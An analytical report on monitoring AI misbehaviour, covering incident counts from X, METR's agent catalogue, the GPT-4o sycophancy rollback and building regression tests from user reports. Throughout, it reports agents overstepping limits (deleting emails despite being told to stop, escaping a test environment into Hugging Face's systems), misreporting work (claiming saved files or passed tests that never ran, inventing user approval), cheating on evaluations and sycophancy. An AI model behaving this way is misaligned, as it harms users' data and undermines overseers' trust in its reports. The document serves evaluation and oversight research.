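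Claude had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, and to exclude or mark down jokes, advertising, long role-play about machine consciousness, and behaviour that the user had deliberately engineered. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. About three-quarters of the incidents only just reached the threshold of 5, and raising it to 6 would have cut the total to 182.

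"Scheming-related" is also a much broader term than deception. It covers agents that openly act against their users' wishes, such as one that kept deleting emails while its user told it to stop. In the highest-scoring incident, which scored 8, an agent offered some code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and published a blog post attacking the volunteer who had rejected the code. The evidence is unusually good, because the volunteer wrote his own account and the agent's owner published its instructions, which had not asked for anything like the attack. But the attack was public, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as covert, so the incident does not meet their own definition.

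Other incidents fit the word "deception" better. One agent twice told its user that it had saved files when it had not, and the user lost the data. Another presented trading results from tests that it had never run.

Most of the harm was minor or easy to repair, though a few users permanently lost data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the more severe cases might come from misunderstood instructions, and that scheming is difficult to establish in any individual incident. They compare their collection to the Yellow Card reports British patients file about suspected side effects of medicines, which are useful together even though some are wrong.

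#### How they checked the scoring

Two experts independently scored 52 posts, and nine language models scored the same posts three times each. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more heavily. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus.

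Claude did not necessarily outperform the experts. Their consensus was usually an average of two scores, which cancels some of each person's errors, so it is easier to agree with than either expert alone. The researchers also chose Claude because it did best of the nine on these same posts, which makes its result look a little better than it would on new ones. The experts saw only the posts, so a forgery that fooled both them and Claude would have counted as agreement.

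The count of unique incidents also contains errors. A program grouped posts by wording, product and type of action. It worked well for the deleted emails, which accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. But it also merged five posts about the coding service Replit, and the researchers' review then split these into five separate incidents, even though the study describes two of the posts as concerning the same deleted database and another two as concerning the same wiped codebase. The study calls this review manual, but its appendix lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it. A few errors like this hardly affect a total of 698, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the true figure could be slightly higher or lower.

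### A hypothetical example of false alarms

The 52 posts were a deliberate mixture of clear examples and irrelevant material, so they can't show how many of the 895 flagged posts were false alarms, a number that depends heavily on how rare real cases are.

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.3% of the 183,420 posts, or about 550, describe real cases. Suppose also that the scoring flags 90% of real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 99.8% of the other posts (its specificity). It would flag about 495 real cases, but it would also wrongly flag 0.2% of the other 182,870 posts, or about 366. About 42% of the roughly 860 flagged posts would therefore be wrongly flagged. This share is high because the 0.2% error rate applies to over 300 times as many posts as there are real cases.

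The total of 860 is close to the actual 895, but this is no evidence that the assumptions are right. Very different assumptions give nearly the same total, even with the sensitivity fixed at 90%:

| Real cases among the posts (hypothetical) | Specificity | Posts flagged | False alarms among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 898 | 82% |
| 0.3% | 99.8% | 861 | 42% |
| 0.5% | 99.96% | 898 | 8% |

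CLTR could find out which row is closest to the truth by picking 200 of the 895 posts at random and asking the people who wrote them for full logs. If 42% of the 200 turned out to be false, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way. Some people would not reply, and forgers would be the least likely to reply. A second random sample, from the rejected posts, would help CLTR estimate how many real cases the scoring had missed.

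### Why incidents rose faster than posts

The study counted 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. The number of posts that mentioned AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

Incidents rose faster than posts about misbehaving AI, so more posting alone doesn't explain the increase. False alarms are also an unlikely explanation, since a constant error rate would have produced only 1.7 times as many, in line with the growth in posts. Well-documented incidents therefore did become more common on X, but this doesn't show that models had become more likely to deceive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method cannot reliably track that.

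Growing use of agents could explain much of the rise. If agents misbehave at a constant rate and people run five times as many sessions, incidents will also increase fivefold. The scoring would exaggerate the effect, because it treats most false statements by chatbots as ordinary errors, while a deleted folder can count as an incident. A shift from chatbots to agents would therefore raise the share of posts that score 5 or more, even if people posted no more than before. To correct for this, CLTR would need to know how many sessions each agent ran, which only the developers know.

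The effects of new models are harder to separate from changes in how people use them. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, all came out in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February. A new model may misbehave more often per session, or its release may lead people to hand over riskier work. Measuring incidents per session for one older model that stayed in use throughout would help, because any rise in that model's rate could not come from a new model.

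Publicity probably also contributed to the rise. The matplotlib attack and the email deletion both happened in February, within the study's last month. Grouping duplicates removes repeated accounts of a famous incident, but it doesn't remove new reports from users who read about the incident and then post screenshots they would otherwise have kept private. Publicity about these two incidents could not explain any rise in the daily count before the stories spread.

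### The Loss of Control Observatory in summer 2026

CLTR has continued this monitoring as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Chinese technology site IT之家 covered CLTR's 28 August update in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. In the 30 days to 7 August it recorded 338, or 11.3 a day, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. In some cases, agents had invented their users' approval for an action. CLTR said most incidents had not caused serious harm.

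The total had reached 1,664 by 9 August. Eastern Eye attributes more than 1,600 incidents to 2026 alone, but it is unclear whether the total also includes incidents from late 2025.

June's figure works out to 5.3 incidents a day, about half the March peak. So the count fell sharply in spring, then nearly doubled in July. A steady increase in models' tendency to misbehave would not by itself produce that pattern, but changes in how people use agents, which models they use or how willing they are to post might.

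In July, news also came out that agents in an internal security test at OpenAI had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026, *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*). IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* discusses several similar incidents that surfaced within a few weeks. Users who read such stories may have started to post things they would once have ignored. The Observatory warns that its figures depend on how widespread AI tools are and how willing people are to post, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026). CLTR could check whether the news had this effect by counting how many of July's posts describe events from earlier months.

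The same article reports CLTR's view that the latest two months had set records and that a larger share of incidents now had serious consequences. The second trend would be harder to explain by publicity if the same scoring rules applied throughout, though it could also reflect people giving agents access to more valuable things.

Newspaper articles and an entry in an online incident monitor all rely on CLTR's count of the rise, so a reader could mistake one source for several. CLTR shared its findings with The Guardian, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the monitor, which detects incidents in news coverage, as its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains. The monitor's entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises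 Safety Concerns* (2026), has a summary written by AI.

Databases that depend on news coverage record far fewer cases. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of all kinds between May and July, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, fewer than the Observatory counted in June alone. The developers' own logs contain far more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many of these might not score a 5 on CLTR's scale, so the totals aren't comparable. But the developers have full logs and know how many sessions they ran, information that posts on X don't provide. The Observatory has asked them to monitor and disclose serious incidents.

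### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller than the Observatory's collection but often has better evidence. It contains 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, for which it has transcripts, and companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from the reports Anthropic publishes with new models. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes rather than how its models behave.

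METR grades each incident on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to hide this). Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

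This is encouraging for anyone who uses a full log to check a user's report, but an agent that had successfully erased its traces would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR also says that it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is, because METR picked its own cases from more than 100 instances of cheating based on how interesting they were. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so the problem extends beyond METR's tests.

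A tester who put several models through the same scenarios could compare how often each one cheats, which neither CLTR's posts nor METR's catalogue allows. Those results still wouldn't show how often models deceive users in ordinary work, because an agent can cheat openly, and everyday tasks may offer fewer opportunities or less reason to cheat.

A low rate in such tests would also be a poor reason to dismiss a user's report, because heavy users give agents enough tasks to see rare behaviour. A high rate would make a complaint more believable, but an investigator would still need the log to tell whether the agent cheated in that user's session.

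## Weighing impressions and quirks before a release

A developer can check a log to see whether an agent deleted a folder, but not whether a model has become too eager to please. Developers often learn of faults in a model's manner from impressions, such as a tester's remark that a new version feels wrong. They then have to decide whether that is enough reason to delay a release. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It released the update, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete.

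### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI, as well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, notes that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

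OpenAI makes an update by giving an existing model more training. During the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes answers to prompts, OpenAI scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results from training the model without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

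Before the launch, OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good, and the people who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The expert testers did not name sycophancy as a problem, but some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the new version because users in the A/B test had responded well.

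| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as expected, and changed the system prompt that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published a detailed account |

Users had quickly found examples. An article that Belshaw excerpts in *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"* describes one person on X who got GPT-4o to validate the statement "Today I realized I am a prophet." It also mentions a teacher who wrote on Reddit about a partner's "ChatGPT psychosis". The teacher said the partner made fewer extreme comments after switching to an earlier model.

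OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought its biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. This criticism is fair, but it relies on hindsight. OpenAI does not say how many testers had doubts, or whether they had felt the same about updates that turned out well. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. If the testers thought all of them felt slightly off, their doubts about this one did not help predict whether it would turn out badly.

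### Why the ratings pointed the wrong way

Ratings from many users helped cause the fault, though a few experienced people made remarks that hinted at it. To see how ratings can mislead, suppose that users propose a harmful plan in one conversation in ten, and that the old model questions these plans while the new one praises them.

| Type of conversation | Share of all conversations | Thumbs up for the old model | Thumbs up for the new model |
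|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 80% | 84% |
| User proposes a harmful plan | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 77% | 83.6% |

The ratings of OpenAI's new model improved most in the conversations where it did the most harm. Sorting the requests would have exposed the routing error in Claude, but it wouldn't have exposed this harm unless someone also read the conversations. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

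Training on ratings can also exaggerate a slight preference. If users prefer the flattering answer 55% of the time, a model trained purely to win their approval should learn to flatter every time, even though users prefer a different answer in the other 45% of cases.

A detailed description includes the reason for a user's judgement. For example, "It told me to resign and never asked whether I had any savings" records what the model did and why the user objected. Someone who liked an answer's accuracy and someone who liked its compliment both click thumbs up, and the developer can't tell them apart in the total.

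Users also rate an answer before they have seen its long-term effects. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Each user sees only their own conversations, where praise can seem deserved. A tester who submits a good business plan and a terrible one, and gets the same praise for both, knows that the praise doesn't depend on the plan's quality.

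Descriptions from a few testers cannot show how often something happens or whether most users would mind. Ratings remain useful for obvious failures, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. The comment "slightly off" named no behaviour and included no example, so it gave OpenAI little to weigh against a page of good results. The episode is therefore a better argument for detailed descriptions than for trusting experts' intuition.

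### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People who know a model in detail are often fond of it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and many wrote about GPT-4o as a friend. OpenAI restored the model within days. The protesters were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier.

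*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August, written by only 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user, who called the model Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

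Some of the anger concerned the way OpenAI had made the change. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to discuss users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. A complaint that OpenAI should have asked its customers may be justified, but it is not evidence about how either model behaves.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign for longer and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and a post could count towards two reasons:

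| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style of conversation or quality of answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal help with work, study or creative projects | 11% |

These percentages are rough. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, and one person has so far checked the reasons in a sample of 200. The percentages are also of posts rather than people, and the average account wrote about ten posts.

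Users have reacted even more strongly to changes in apps designed for companionship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a study of Reddit posts about Replika, a companion app that removed erotic role-play. Replika users expressed more sadness than ChatGPT users did after the switch to GPT-5, and more often said they had lost the companion's personality entirely. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to long for its former state.

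#### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many campaigners said newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each script five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored every reply on six scales from 1 to 10.

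| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but the other two were. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. A person in distress would find it hard to notice that a warm reply had missed the danger, so users' devotion to GPT-4o is poor evidence that it was safe.

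Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misread a change in the models' caution as a loss of empathy. Their test is too weak to show this. They instructed all three models to "Be warm", which could have removed the difference users were complaining about. The models scored close to 9 out of 10 for empathy, which left little room for differences to show. Nobody compared the AI judge's scores with a clinician's, and the judge was a product of Keeman's company. The test also used GPT-5-mini, the smallest of its generation, and the version of GPT-4o available to programmers. According to Wu, OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT's users knew.

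OpenAI's response suggests that users had noticed something real about GPT-4o's manner. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying customers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. This feedback also shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more ways to adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

#### What attached users can tell a developer

People who fear losing a model's personality watch it closely. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that members compared model versions in detail. In about 22% of their discussions of models, they reported that a companion's personality had drifted within the same version.

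User reports that a model has changed can be accurate. In September 2025, ChatGPT began moving some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected. According to Wu, OpenAI announced this on 2 September, and the head of ChatGPT confirmed it on 27 September after further controversy. Someone who complained that GPT-4o had turned cold halfway through a conversation might have been talking to another model.

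A developer should look for the part of a complaint that describes behaviour. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over the loss of a friend, and an English-speaking user who found that the new model sometimes contradicted itself. Testers can check for the contradictions. The first user's distress doesn't show that the new model is worse, but a developer should consider it when deciding how to retire a model.

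VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports the view that the campaign to keep the model was itself evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. But people would also campaign for a model that was simply good at its job, so the campaign alone doesn't show that there was a problem. Transcripts could help distinguish the two cases by showing whether the model ever disagreed with the users who loved it.

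OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Out of 500 million users, that would be 500,000 people. Supporters were still campaigning in October, when one proposed that OpenAI release the trained model for others to run, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI will shut down the last general versions available to programmers on 14 January 2027.

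### Two quirks and who noticed them

#### Claude's spiritual conversations

By mid-April 2025, users had been posting examples of Claude drifting towards spiritual themes. The post *Is Claude a mystic?* describes a game called Banana Quest, in which its author mostly typed the actions that Claude Opus suggested. The story moved from a talking monkey to healing the world's trauma and a "cosmic dance of creation and destruction". The author admitted it was unclear how much such results depended on prompting or on people choosing the best examples. So that others could check, the author predicted that spiritual content would appear after around 30 messages and become consistent after about 50.

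Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, two researchers at Anthropic, had seen similar material online. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, they say they had expected it to need much more steering. Fish then let many pairs of Claude models talk to each other with as little guidance as possible. Nearly all the conversations moved from consciousness to gratitude and then to a kind of blissful calm. In May 2025, Anthropic described this "spiritual bliss" state in its published assessment of Claude Opus 4.

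Users noticed the drift first, and Anthropic showed that it was common without special prompts. But Anthropic did not confirm everything users had posted. Bowman tried to produce the darker, prophetic conversations that were popular online, using prompts in the same style, and got almost none. The cause of the drift is also uncertain. Each model may amplify the other's warmth, but Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, pointed out that this should make conversations ever more excited, whereas they eventually become quiet.

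#### OpenAI's goblins

Credit for discovering the goblins is more mixed, because a safety researcher suggested the first count. When GPT-5.4 came out, both users and staff noticed more mentions of the creatures. OpenAI then compared ChatGPT's optional personalities and found that one, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses.

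OpenAI next compared training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. As mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in other answers. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the habit too. Futurism's *Creature Feature* reports that users posted examples and that OpenAI published its explanation after the press had covered the story.

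As with the flattery, a reward signal had encouraged an unwanted habit. Users could see the habit, but tracing it to the reward signal required access to the training records.

### Recording an impression so that it can count

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, let users opt in to an early trial to give feedback, and announce small changes more fully. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* now list changes to a model's default personality, such as one on 22 January 2026. But OpenAI still has to decide which of its testers' impressions should delay a launch.

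A tester's record could look like this invented one:

> 22 April, 10:00. I have seen no test results. The new version praises plans that the current one questions. I told both that I was giving up a secure job to sell ice sculptures in the desert. The new version called this brave in all five attempts, while the current one asked about savings in four out of five. I think there is a 70% chance that, within a week of release, users will post examples of the new version approving dangerous plans. I use the current version every day and like its manner.

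The tester should write down a prediction before seeing any scores, because good results can make people play down their doubts. After a public failure, people may remember doubts that they never expressed. The prediction needs a deadline and a probability so that it can turn out to be wrong. The developer should decide in advance what a warning will trigger. A sensible rule is to delay the launch until someone has checked the tester's examples, which may take only a day or two.

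Several testers should write their records before they talk to each other. Suppose one update in ten has a particular fault, and each of five testers has a 50% chance of noticing the fault if it exists and a 10% chance of reporting it if it does not.

| Testers who must report the same fault | Chance of catching a real fault | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
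| At least 1 | 97% | 41% | 21% |
| At least 2 | 81% | 8% | 53% |
| At least 3 | 50% | 0.9% | 87% |

If checking the examples is much less trouble than a bad launch, two reports are a reasonable threshold. This threshold assumes the reports are independent, so it doesn't hold if two testers are repeating a complaint they heard from someone else. It also assumes the testers name the same fault, since three people who say a model "feels off" may mean three different things.

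The examples let someone else test the impression. A colleague can run the ice-sculpture prompt on both versions, remove the labels and ask a third person which answers are flattering. Because the original tester may have picked unusually bad examples, the colleague should also write new prompts of the same kind.

After the launch, someone other than the tester should score the prediction. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so a 70% prediction scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. If one update in ten goes wrong, a person who always says 10% will average 0.09 without trying the model. A tester has to average less than that over many predictions before their probabilities deserve extra weight.

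This record is slow to build because a developer may release only a few major updates a year, and if it holds one back, nobody finds out how the public would have reacted. The developer can build the record faster by including old versions with known histories in the tests, without telling anyone which they are. Testers who repeatedly fail to flag a version like the one of 25 April 2025, or who condemn versions that caused no trouble, should have less influence on the next launch.

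Devoted users belong among the testers because they may be the first to notice a difference. The developer can ask them to tell the old and new versions apart without labels and to explain how they did it. People who have no favourite can then judge from the examples whether the new version is worse.

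## Turning confirmed reports into tests

After a developer fixes a confirmed fault, a later change to the model, the harness or the system prompt can bring it back. A test that runs on every new version can help the developer notice it before users do. To build one, someone has to reduce the report to the smallest example that reproduces the fault, vary that example, write a scoring rule, measure how often the fault occurs in real use, and decide what result should block a release.

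### One false claim, from report to test

The example of the programmer's report about the invoice agent is invented, including all its numbers. In it, the developer has the log, which shows that the agent edited the code, never ran the tests and then reported that they had all passed.

The session is 140 messages long and full of customers' details, so an engineer cuts it down. She removes one part at a time and keeps each cut if the agent still makes the false claim. She ends up with the request "Fix the rounding bug and make sure the tests pass," one file that contains the bug, and a test command that can't start because a package is missing. The agent falsely claims success in 6 of 20 runs of this version. She needs about 20 runs after every cut, because with only a few she could miss the false claim by chance and wrongly conclude that the part she had just removed was essential.

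She then writes 50 variants with different programming languages, requests and obstacles, such as a time limit or a lack of permission. Some replace the tests with another check, such as reopening a spreadsheet to compare totals. In ten variants the tests run normally, so an agent can't get full marks by always saying it couldn't check. She hides 20 of the 50 from the people who train the model.

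The scoring rule compares the agent's final message with the log:

| What the log shows | What the agent says | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The tests never ran | "All tests pass" | Fail |
| The tests passed, but the agent edited the code afterwards | "All tests pass" | Fail |
| The tests never ran | "This should work, but I couldn't run the tests" | Pass |
| The tests passed after the last edit | "All tests pass" | Pass |
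| The tests passed after the last edit | "I couldn't run the tests" | Fail |

A program can read the log, but deciding whether a message claims success takes some judgement. A language model makes that decision, and two people label 200 messages to find out how often the model is wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test, which counts misleading statements in a coding agent's final message, including false reports of verification. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made them about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out its standard instructions against it, so neither model's rate applies to ordinary work.

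The invoice agent's 30% doesn't apply to ordinary work either. To find the rate in ordinary work, the developer runs the scoring rule on 50,000 coding sessions from users who have allowed this. The rule flags 40 sessions and an engineer confirms 30 of them, a rate of 6 in every 10,000 sessions. At a million sessions a week, that would mean about 600 false claims.

The developer should set the threshold before testing the next model, so that nobody is tempted to choose one the model meets. Suppose the developer wants to be 95% sure that the agent makes false claims in less than 1% of test runs. With 500 runs, it can allow only one failure. A model with a true rate of 0.5% meets that standard but would pass only 29% of the time. With 2,000 runs, the developer can allow 12 failures, and the same model would pass 79% of the time.

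Finally, the developer should write to the programmer to confirm the false claim, explain that nobody had swapped in a cheaper model, and name the version that contains the fix. After the complaints of spring 2026, Anthropic opened an account on X and central threads on GitHub to explain its product decisions. These reach many people, but someone who sent in a session can't tell from them whether it helped.

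### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI builds one test directly from user reports. It takes ChatGPT conversations that users flagged for factual errors, removes identifying details and has a new model respond to them. It then counts how often the new answer contains any error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. This result is hard to assess. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained in Fortune (2026) that the system card gave "barely any details" about OpenAI's hallucination test and left out the number of items.

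A developer who reuses failed conversations also has to rerun the old model on them. Suppose the developer collects 100 sessions in which the invoice agent made its false claim. If the agent makes that claim 30% of the time under those conditions, the unchanged agent would repeat it in only about 30 of the sessions on a rerun. A new model that also repeats it in 30 may look like a great improvement over the original 100 failures but be no better than the old model.

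#### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Flagged conversations can't show how common a fault is. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate this before a model is released. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next answer. Automated graders count known faults in the answers, and a separate automated audit looks for new ones. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to see how accurate the estimates were.

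In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information first. They excluded temporary chats, corporate accounts and conversations with attached files.

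The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for a fault OpenAI already knew about, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute the error to differences between the simulation and the live system, which OpenAI may be able to fix. But anyone relying on that forecast would have thought the fault had almost disappeared.

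Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and services that have since changed, and an unreleased model could do real damage if it acted on live ones. OpenAI therefore has a second model imitate the tools' replies, using a copy of the original code. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks this way. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Minor flags, which often concern exaggerated claims of success like the invoice agent's, fell from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%.

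Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. Its reasoning showed signs of that suspicion in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the gap in serious flags was just as large among tasks where neither model showed such signs.

Researchers outside OpenAI can try the method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that forecasts based on WildChat were on average within about a factor of three of the real rates. The errors were about 37 times larger for six agent-related faults, including lying about tools and misrepresenting whether work was finished. Outsiders would therefore learn little from WildChat about how often agents falsely claim to have run tests.

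#### Anthropic's analysis of usage

Anthropic measures faults in real use with a tool, now called Anthropic Insights, that keeps its researchers from reading the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tool. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each one, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user. The tool groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers see only descriptions and totals.

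In 2026 Anthropic ran the tool for three outside groups, with about 250,000 conversations each. METR's sample came from Claude Code and covered the periods before and after a model release, which is the comparison needed to test a complaint about a new version. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and could not. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size.

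Larger minimums protect users but hide rare faults. A fault that affects 1 conversation in 100,000 would appear only two or three times in a sample of 250,000. The tool can also exaggerate common faults. Anthropic warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question requires one, so the question needs "no issues" as a possible answer.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of about 38,000 conversations where people asked what to do in their own lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude gave in more often when users pushed back. Anthropic wrote artificial conversations with the same patterns of pushback and used them to train its next models. To test the new models, it had them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback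 button.

Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice. Anthropic acknowledges that many other things changed between the two models, so it can't tell how much the new training contributed. It could have found out by training a second copy of the model without the artificial conversations, but that would have been expensive.

### Did the promised reforms work?

After the faults of August 2025, Anthropic promised evaluations that could more reliably tell a working system from a broken one, continuous tests on its live systems, and better tools for following up complaints without invading users' privacy. About six months later, its tests again failed to reproduce what users were seeing, at least at first.

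But the 2025 faults were in Anthropic's servers and chips, while the 2026 faults were in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic says that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that the servers were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it took weeks to find the faults there. The new tests may be why, though Anthropic does not say so.

| Change in 2026 | What tests showed before release | Should the 2025 reforms have caught it? |
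|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Slightly lower intelligence, which Anthropic accepted | No. The tests detected the drop, and Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind |
| Lost reasoning | Nothing | Only if the continuous tests had included Claude Code sessions left idle for an hour |
| Limit on words | Nothing, until a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop | Yes. More sensitive evaluations were what Anthropic had promised |

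The word limit is therefore the best evidence that the reforms fell short, though it lasted only four days. The other two faults show that the reforms were too narrow. Anthropic had concentrated on the part of the product that had just failed, but a fault in any part can affect users.

Anthropic's promises of April 2026 follow the same pattern. It said it would run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, have more of its staff use the public version, and introduce changes gradually if they might reduce quality. These measures would probably have caught the word limit. Anthropic could show whether they work on new kinds of fault by publishing a list of later faults and whether its tests or its users found each one first.

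#### OpenAI's promise to block launches

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It has since built many of the necessary tests, and its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 included scores for mental health and emotional reliance.

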